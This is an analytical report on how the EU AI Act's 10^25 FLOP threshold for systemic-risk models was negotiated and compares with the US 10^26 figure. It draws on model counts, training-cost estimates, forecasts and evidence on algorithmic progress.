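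The talks nearly collapsed on 9 November. France, Germany and Italy rejected binding duties for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against rules for models. Ten days later the Commission circulated a compromise. According to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), it acted because the dispute threatened to derail the whole law.

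The Commission's compromise replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept a stricter class for models with systemic risk. Kohn and van Neerven report that computing power would be the initial measure of that risk. This is the earliest version described in the press that used compute to decide which models had extra duties. Two days later all three institutions discussed the compromise, which became the basis for the rest of the talks. Later that month, Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that MEPs were still asking for criteria that could change with the technology.

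| Date | Version | How it identified the strongest models | Compute figure | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | It didn't | None | Documented |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Guidelines on large training runs, for monitoring only | None | Documented |
| October 2023 | Spanish presidency's plan | "Very capable" models, undefined | None | Reported |
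| 5 November 2023 | Presidency draft | Commission to decide within 18 months | None | Reported |
| 8 November 2023 | Paper from Parliament's negotiators | Four criteria with thresholds | Not reported | Reported |
| 19 November 2023 | Commission compromise | Computing power at first | Not reported | Reported |
| 28 November 2023 | Presidency note to ambassadors | Compute and business users | 10^26 | Documented |
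| 6 December 2023 | Compromise text, version 4 | Compute | 10^25 | Documented, from a leak |

The final Act combines the two positions in the November dispute by putting a number in the law, as Parliament wanted, and giving the Commission the power to change it. That dispute over who should decide explains better than any research paper why the Act contains a figure at all.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

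The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains two numerical tests. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations (typed as "10~26") would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union would be presumed to have a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the compromise as a whole and added specific questions about energy use and open-source models, but not about 10^26.

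The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that by 6 December the automatic business-user test was gone. The proposal presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations and refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute, a word missing from the November draft. It lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, as Parliament preferred. The November draft had used implementing acts, which give the member states more control.

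The leaked text has signs of haste. One clause lets the AI Office classify a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", although that clause was itself point b) by then. Recital 111 of the final Act still includes "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as a separate ground for systemic risk, which looks like a leftover from the deleted test.

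Negotiators accepted the 10^25 threshold almost at once. According to Agence Europe, they settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first 22 hours of a final session that lasted more than 37. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as systemic. Two days later, Deutsch's *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) reported the threshold from an EU document but described it as a speed, in operations per second, rather than a total.

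### Who lowered it

None of these drafts or reports names the person or institution that replaced 10^26 with 10^25. The leaked text marks its changes "in relation to Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one earlier version. Commission staff are therefore the most likely to have typed the new figure, but they were drafting a compromise, and either Parliament or the presidency could have asked for the change.

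Four motives are plausible, and more than one may have been at work.

The simplest explanation is that the negotiators wanted the class to include existing models. No model in Bas's table exceeds 10^26, so a threshold at that level would have covered nothing on the market through compute alone. The Commission later gave a similar explanation.

The second possibility is that the lower threshold made up for the loss of the business-user test. Under the November draft, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could still have come under the stricter rules if it had enough European business customers, as OpenAI's GPT-4 probably did. Once the drafters removed that test, a 10^26 threshold would have left GPT-4 outside the stricter rules unless officials designated it. Both changes occurred in the same eight days, but no source connects them, so this is an inference.

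Parliament may also have pushed for a lower figure. It wanted stricter rules than the Commission's compromise offered, and a threshold ten times lower would cover more models sooner. Again, the only evidence for this is that the change suited Parliament.

The last motive, protecting European companies, would explain why the negotiators did not go below 10^25, though not why they moved away from 10^26. France, Germany and Italy were worried about their own companies. No European developer appears in Bas's table, so even a threshold of 10^24 would have exempted them all at first, but not for long. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, the hardware time for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, so a 10^24 run would cost about $700,000, which Mistral could have paid many times over. A threshold of 10^25 gave European companies more room to grow before the stricter rules applied to them.

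### The American figure

The Europeans very probably took their 10^26 from Biden's order. Their draft appeared four weeks after he signed it, and policymakers in Brussels knew the American figure, which Bas, for one, had quoted to them. But 10^26 had also circulated in Europe before the order. It was the top figure in Moës and Ryan's tiers and appeared in the appendix that Bas cited in October. The case that the order was the source rests on the timing and on the fact that no other government had yet put a compute threshold into force.

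The drafters apparently put an American number into a structure they already knew from the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022. That act presumes that a platform is an important gateway for businesses if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A company that meets these thresholds can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it should not count as a gatekeeper. The November draft of the AI Act uses the same figure of 10,000 business users and nearly the same wording for a provider that wants to contest its classification.

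The negotiators then abandoned the number. If the order supplied the first European figure, it influenced the final one mainly by giving them a starting point to move away from. The AI Act would probably have had a compute criterion without the order, since Google was arguing against one in October, but the first draft might have begun at a different value.

### The Commission's explanation

The European Commission explains in its published questions and answers that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. It acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose such risks, which is one reason it can designate models individually.

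Officials had said something similar at a Commission press briefing on 11 December 2023, straight after the deal. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an official said the figure was aimed at the frontier models of the day, but denied that the negotiators had discussed whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine, covering the same briefing in *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, complained that it was completely unclear who the stricter rules were for.

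It is hard to choose a number that captures current frontier models without considering which models those are. GPT-4 was the best known, and Google announced Gemini on the day the final session opened. If the political negotiators' technical staff had already compared the figure with existing models, the official's statement may be literally true of the negotiators themselves, who had dozens of other disputes to settle in those 37 hours. The official may also have wanted to avoid confirming a company's legal status before the law existed. The Commission has stated the purpose of the threshold, but how officials decided that 10^25 would serve that purpose is not documented.

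The drafters would have needed either private information from companies or outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's, of how much compute the largest models had used. The Commission, which probably drafted the number, cites Epoch in its questions and answers for the cost of a training run at the threshold. This makes it more plausible that Commission staff had looked at Epoch's estimates in 2023, but doesn't prove it, because the citation dates from after the Act and concerns cost.

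Recital 111, as the European Commission publishes it, states that thresholds "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This is a harder test than capturing the most advanced models of 2023, which a threshold could do perfectly and still predict risk badly. Meeting it would require evidence that models above 10^25 FLOP differ from models below it in their capabilities and the harm they might cause. The scaling experiments provide some of that evidence for capabilities, but they did not measure the dangers listed in the leaked draft's recital on systemic risk, such as misuse and loss of control.

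The recital is internally consistent if the number was only a starting point. It calls the threshold "initial" and says that officials should supplement it with benchmarks. Its use of "generality" echoes Moës and Ryan, who wanted to sort models by generality because it predicted risk, and to use compute until something better was available. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also depends on generality, so the drafters may not have needed their blueprint. Even so, the research proposals match the recital's reasoning much more closely than the number in Article 51.

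In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues that lawmakers added systemic risk late in the drafting and used it as a proxy for their uncertainty about the models. The November draft partly supports him, since it defined models with systemic risk as those with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when their developers build and release them. If uncertainty was the concern, a threshold at the edge of current experience makes sense and need not predict harm, but it should move as experience grows. By April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) called the figure outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, governments had urged the Commission to update it.

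### What became of the 10^24 advice

Bas got most of the design he asked for and none of the numbers. His two papers can be compared with the leaked draft point by point:

| Bas's advice | Draft of 6 December 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| A separate class for the most capable models | Adopted |
| Compute as the first measure, with benchmarks later | Adopted |
| An initial threshold of 10^24 | 10^25 |
| No number in the law, with the Commission setting it | A number in the law, with the Commission able to change it |
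| Evaluation by independent experts | Evaluation and adversarial testing, with no requirement for outsiders |
| No exemption for openly released models in the top class | Adopted |

The matches don't prove that anyone followed his advice, since Moës and Ryan had also proposed a tier based on compute, and Parliament had already refused to exempt open-source foundation models. But the matches do suggest that by December the general approach had wide support among the people advising the negotiators, while the level of the threshold did not.

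A threshold of 10^25 covered far fewer models than 10^24 would have. On Epoch's figures, 10^24 would have covered models from seven organisations, while 10^25 covered only GPT-4. Moës and Ryan's cutting-edge tier would have covered about ten providers. In his first reaction to the deal, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Philipp Hacker (2023) placed models at around 10^24 below GPT-4 and Gemini. That lower group included PaLM 2, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, and millions of people were using a product built on GPT-3.5.

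The choice among these outcomes depended on which models the negotiators wanted to regulate. Bas wanted a safety margin below the strongest models and was prepared to regulate several that nobody considered dangerous. The Commission wanted to regulate the most advanced ones. For that aim, Epoch's table left a narrow range of thresholds, between PaLM 2 at 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. Any threshold in that range would have covered GPT-4 and no other model in the table, and 10^25 is the only power of ten in the range.

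This is the strongest argument that the estimates influenced the European figure, but it is still an inference, and it depends on the estimates being right. The estimate for PaLM 2 is below 10^25 by a factor of less than 1.4, well within the error Epoch allows even for its more confident figures. A negotiator who thought the line fell clearly between OpenAI's model and Google's was therefore relying on more precision than the estimates had.

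## How many models each threshold covers

The Commission wanted 10^25 to cover the most advanced models, and the American drafters probably wanted 10^26 to cover the generation after GPT-4. The models companies have trained since then show how long each threshold worked as intended.

### The wait for 10^26

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest training run had to grow by a factor of 4.8 to reach the US threshold. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 4.8 ÷ ln g years. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Reaching the threshold would take 11.6 months at fivefold growth and 13.5 months at fourfold growth. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at these rates the first 10^26 model should have come out between March and the end of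 April 2024, four to six months after Biden signed the order.

There is no public estimate of such a model from that spring. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues last checked the sources for their book chapter *From Principles to Rules* (2024) in July 2024, and the chapter still described the order as covering systems "more advanced than any that exist today". The first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4.

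The projection put the crossing about ten months too early, but its growth rate was right. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4, or almost exactly fivefold growth per year. The largest run jumped from well below the 10^26 threshold to well above it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok-3, was below it at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month before Grok-3's release, so no model publicly estimated to exceed 10^26 came out while it was in force. But Grok-3 had probably passed the threshold during training by then. Epoch treats about 100 days as typical for training runs like those of GPT-4 and Grok-3. Even if a 100-day run ended on the last day of February, it would have started on 20 November 2024 and, at a steady pace, reached 10^26 operations around 12 December. That date is an estimate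 based on the release month and a rounded duration. Because the order also covered planned training, xAI should have told the Commerce Department well before the release, but no public record shows what it reported.

Fifteen months without a covered release isn't a failure for a rule about the next generation of models, because officials would have had time to prepare. But it means nobody can use a released model to judge whether the reports made any difference.

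### Models above the EU threshold

Epoch AI reported over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations as of June 2025. Epoch AI names 33 of them, and sorts them by how much it trusts the evidence:

| Confidence | Models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large |
| Speculative | 10 | o1, Claude Opus 4, Sora |

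Epoch has numerical estimates for only 25 of the 33 models, and 13 of those estimates are below 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If those 13 estimates were three times too high, the models would be under the threshold and the count would fall to 20. Epoch thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule out that they are above it, and including them all would raise the count to 55. The figure of 33 is a guess, but a better one than 20 or 55 because the errors are unlikely to all go the same way.

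Some entries are very close to the 10^25 threshold. Inflection AI reported training Inflection-2 with exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's presumption applies only above that number. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor.

The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. Epoch leaves out fine-tuned variants of a listed model because it expects EU regulators not to treat them separately unless the changes significantly alter the model's risk. But it lists o1 and o3 separately while suggesting that OpenAI built them on an earlier model. If both came from GPT-4o, three entries share one large training run. The list also included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and it can't include models that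 companies haven't disclosed.

Even with those doubts, the class was no longer limited to "the most advanced models". By mid-2025 it covered models from twelve developers, including Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Huawei's Pangu Ultra was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fortieth of Grok-3's compute. Three entries, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, are video generators. Epoch listed them because they beat a Meta video model trained with slightly under 10^25 operations, and because OpenAI and Google had more compute than Meta had used.

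The list also included Mistral Large, released in February 2024, which Epoch put at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a low-precision estimate. If the negotiators chose 10^25 partly to leave European companies room to grow, Mistral may have passed the threshold less than three months after the December deal, well before the duties began to apply.

In the autumn of 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission hadn't named the companies, and receiving a request for information doesn't mean that a company has a model above the threshold. Still, the group is far larger than the ten or so providers that Moës and Ryan counted in their top tier in September 2023.

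### Models above the US threshold

Far fewer models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP than above 10^25. Epoch's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok-3 would still be above the threshold if its estimate were three times too high, but the range for Claude Opus 4 includes values below it. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, is a third, at about 5 × 10^26. The background to *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened that September, refers only to "some recent models" as probably above 10^26.

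In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Had the largest run kept growing at 4.6 times a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap between Grok 4 and that projection, since Epoch notes that frontier developers have been publishing fewer training details. A real pause in growth in 2025 explains another part.

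Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, attributes the pause in scaling to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. Each earlier version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 advanced chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 but also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training, which improves a model after its main training run, offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect a new main run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

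The pause made the US threshold an odd filter for 2025 models. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI's flagship was probably below 10^26 FLOP on Epoch's figures. Grok 4 was well above it, though Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If the order had stayed in force with its interim threshold, xAI would have had to report Grok 4, but OpenAI might not have had to report GPT-5.

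### Forecasts of the count

The earliest widely cited projection after the order covered the size of the largest training run rather than the number of models. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), by Paul Scharre, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that is 2.1 × 10^28 operations, 2,100 times the EU threshold and 210 times the US one. Reaching that level in 2029 would require compute to grow about 3.2 times a year, slower than the rate Epoch has measured.

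Scharre also projected that effective compute, which adjusts actual compute for better algorithms, would reach about a million times GPT-4's. CNAS (2024) overstated this finding when it announced the report with a headline about models becoming "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, a million times the compute halves a model's loss, and nobody knows how many times more powerful that makes the model.

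Epoch's 2025 report tried to count models. It first projected the largest run for each year from three inputs:

- how much developers spend on the hardware for it;
- how much computing speed a dollar buys;
- how long the run lasts.

Epoch then assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below the largest model's roughly as it had been since 2010, and sampled as many models from that distribution as it expected developers to release. It built three scenarios by varying spending, the total number of models and the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. The totals are cumulative and include only models that would meet Epoch's notability criteria.

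| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The spending figures rest partly on judgement. Epoch asked 13 of its staff for forecasts, then lowered the median for 2030 from about $300 billion after finding that this would require an implausible amount of electricity. The early counts depend most on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030 that hardly matters, because in every scenario the largest run is far beyond 10^26 and most models above that threshold are no longer near the frontier.

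The median scenario also projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, more than the three with public estimates. The pause in large runs may explain the difference, or Epoch's data may be missing models whose developers disclosed too little. The conservative scenario is more useful for a regulator. It assumes disappointing progress, a plateau in spending and only three models a year near the frontier, but still projects 61 models above the threshold by 2030.

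In June 2025, Epoch found 33 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The median scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, some eighteen months later. At growth of 4.6 times a year, compute also takes about eighteen months to increase tenfold (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6 = 1.5 years). This rough comparison suggests that with a threshold of 10^26, EU regulators would face the same number of models about a year and a half later.

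### What it costs to reach each line

Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) estimated the cost in dollars of training runs at both thresholds. His company, Anthropic, had proposed 10^26 to the US government the year before. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Each chip then does 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. He multiplied the resulting cost by 1.5 to account for bugs and hardware failures in real runs.

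| Step | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| With the extra 50% | $10.4 million | $104 million |

He calculated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million on the older A100 chip, at 60% of peak speed and $0.80 an hour, before adding anything for failures.

Clark's $69 million almost equals Heim and Koessler's $70 million, but Heim and Koessler assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's peak speed compared with 8-bit, and much higher utilisation, which offsets the slower speed. With 16-bit arithmetic and Clark's other assumptions, the rent would be $139 million. Neither law takes numerical precision into account, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the same FLOP count for about half the money.

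Clark inferred that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many, probably including Mistral, had spent $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Nobody has published the number that the negotiators expected, but the growth to twelve developers by mid-2025 fits his prediction.

The cost has probably fallen since. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the computing speed a dollar buys would grow by about 1.3 times a year, close to its earlier estimate of 1.4. At that rate, Clark's $104 million would fall to about $54 million over the two and a half years to autumn 2026, and his $10.4 million to about $5.4 million. These figures are rough because Epoch's trend is for buying chips and servers, and rents also depend on how scarce chips are.

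### Why a fixed line becomes a broad one

On Epoch's figures, the leading companies move further above a fixed threshold mainly because they spend more, and cheaper chips play a minor part. In Epoch's median scenario, spending on hardware for the largest training run continues to grow at its historical rate of about threefold a year. Price-performance is projected to grow 1.3-fold a year, and the length of the run initially grows about 1.13-fold a year. Together, these increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend that Epoch reports. Companies behind the leaders then cross the threshold as their own budgets grow, helped a little by falling prices.

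They have the chips to do it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total, which leaves a great deal for everyone else.

The effect on the two legal thresholds is easiest to see by comparing them with the largest known run at different dates:

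| Largest known run | Compute (FLOP) | EU threshold as a share | US threshold as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% | 476% |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2% | 20% |

A regulator that wants to watch only the leading models could set the threshold as a share of the largest model's compute instead of a fixed number. Heim and Koessler had mentioned a threshold of one tenth. In late 2023, a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and seven of the nine models in Bas's table exceeded that. In June 2025, a tenth of Grok-3's would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six models on Epoch's list had estimates above it, while eight more had no estimate. Over the same period, the fixed EU threshold went from covering one model in Bas's table to covering 33 on Epoch's list.

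Epoch also forecasts that a relative threshold would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. In its median scenario, the number of new models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute rises to 11 a year by 2030. That makes perhaps 40 or 50 models between 2025 and 2030, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch concluded that governments with a fixed threshold would need either to add staff or to adjust the threshold over time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wanted definitions that change over time, but based on capabilities as well as compute.

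A developer can compare its planned compute with a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, but a relative threshold depends on a rival's total, which the developer can't know. If the estimate for Grok-3 is off by up to a factor of three, a tenth of Grok-3's compute could be anywhere from 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the US threshold. A regulator that already receives compute reports could solve this for companies by publishing a new figure each year, provided that every leading developer reported to it.

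If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known training run, one company's decision could also change it for everyone. Without Grok-3, the largest known run in February 2025 would have been GPT-4.5's, which would have put the threshold at 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's fixed 10^25. xAI's run would have raised it sevenfold and released several other developers from their duties without making their models any safer.

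By mid-2025, the 10^25 threshold was too low to single out the most advanced models. If it is meant to mark a level of danger first reached around GPT-4, it could rightly cover all 33 models on Epoch's list, and might even need to fall because algorithms are improving. Epoch cites estimates that algorithms become 1.8 to 5.3 times more efficient each year. After three years at those rates, a training run of 10^25 operations would match one of about 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 operations using the older methods.

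## Later tests of compute as a stand-in for capability and risk

Since 2023, developers have found ways to get more capability from the same training compute, including better algorithms, new kinds of training, longer answers and small models that learn from large ones. Researchers have also tested the link between compute and benchmark scores on thousands of models, but nobody has run a comparable test of the link between compute and harm.

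### Algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), apparently the Epoch researchers whose forthcoming results Bas had quoted to EU negotiators. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

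Suppose that reaching some capability took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order. Three years later it would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

That is well under half the EU threshold. At this rate, the compute needed would have fallen below 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years, around the end of 2025.

Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it found so few pairs.

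*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found slower progress than Ho and colleagues had estimated. It could account for only about a 3,360-fold gain over ten years, or 2.25-fold a year, compared with their estimate of 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. It also found that the gains depend on scale. For tiny runs of 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms might bring only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict.

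| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 2.25 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 8.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
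| 10 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 |

Only the slowest rate leaves the requirement above the EU threshold after three years. But these calculations all assume steady progress, and past progress was uneven. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the gains that the 2025 paper measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from following DeepMind's advice to train smaller models on more text. Developers can't make either change a second time, so the average rate of the past decade is a weak guide to the next three years.

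Algorithmic progress undermines the idea that a fixed compute threshold marks a fixed level of capability. The idea that a larger training run produces a more capable model than a smaller one at any given time still holds, because the companies with the most compute also use the better algorithms. The threshold also still spares small developers, since training with 10^26 operations costs the same whichever algorithm a company uses. This is less reassuring than it was, however, because a small company can now build the kind of model the threshold once covered while staying below it.

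### Tests against benchmark scores

Epoch AI has plotted training compute against scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little or no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

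The trend is clear across many models, but it can fail badly when comparing two. The following GPQA Diamond results, from Epoch's data, show how far individual models can stray from it:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
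| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, or an eighth if GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch's range, 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator using the EU threshold to find the models best at these questions would have picked Mistral Large and GPT-4 and missed DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B. Compute predicted scores better within a single developer's model family. The larger Llama 3.1 model used about five times the compute of the smaller one and scored six points higher, close to the eight points the trend predicts.

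In the largest test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 versions of models and six benchmarks to estimate how high a score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, meaning the compute for the main run in which a model learns to predict text. For each benchmark, they used models from one period to fit a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether the next period's models stayed under it.

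On four of the six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science questions and multi-step reasoning, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. The mathematics benchmark was the main exception, because the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. The same pattern held for 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026.

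A ceiling of this kind is close to what a regulator needs from a filter, because exempting every model below a threshold requires believing that even the best of them are safe. The results support that belief for knowledge, which still seems to depend on size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose from 15% to 52% over the period, while the ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94%. An exemption for small models would have become outdated much faster if the concern were mathematics rather than knowledge.

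There are reasons for caution about the 2026 result. Using compute modestly reduced the average error in the share of models under the curve, from 3.6 points with a flat ceiling that ignored compute to 2.2. Most of the models had openly available weights, and few such models have crossed 10^25 FLOP, so the test provides little evidence about the range where the legal thresholds lie. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a similar curve to closed models of known compute on GPQA Diamond, but developers disclose the compute of too few closed models for a thorough test. Epoch's trends leave out o1 and many other top performers because their compute is undisclosed.

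Epoch AI notes that general capabilities correlate strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so a graph that covers several years overstates how much compute alone contributes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used both compute and release date as predictors, and suggested that release date works well because it captures progress in both compute and methods.

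### Reasoning training and DeepSeek

Until 2024, almost all the compute for a language model went into pre-training. In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI puts the share at 90% to 99% when the EU drafted the AI Act. After pre-training, developers adjusted the model in a stage called post-training, mainly to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

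Reasoning models gain much more from post-training. The developer uses a form of reinforcement learning, giving the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, and letting it write long attempts. A program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more likely. The model learns to break problems down and detect its own mistakes, and it writes much longer answers when people use it.

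Reasoning training produced large gains for the compute it used. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, and Epoch guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. If each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a developer would have needed about 260 times the compute to gain the same 29 points. This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because o1 also uses far more compute for each answer. Epoch has elsewhere estimated that reasoning techniques reduce the pre-training compute needed by about a factor of ten.

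The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail to calculate an example. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. DeepSeek reported that the base model, V3, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its pre-training took:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

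Epoch estimates that the reinforcement learning added a fifth to the training compute, for a total of about 3.9 × 10^24 operations. The EU's cumulative count includes both stages, but the total is still well under half the 10^25 threshold. The score on the competition rose sevenfold, though that much extra compute hardly changes a model's legal position.

Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, published in spring 2025, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said officials should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks. The Commission could still designate a DeepSeek model individually, an option the US order had lacked.

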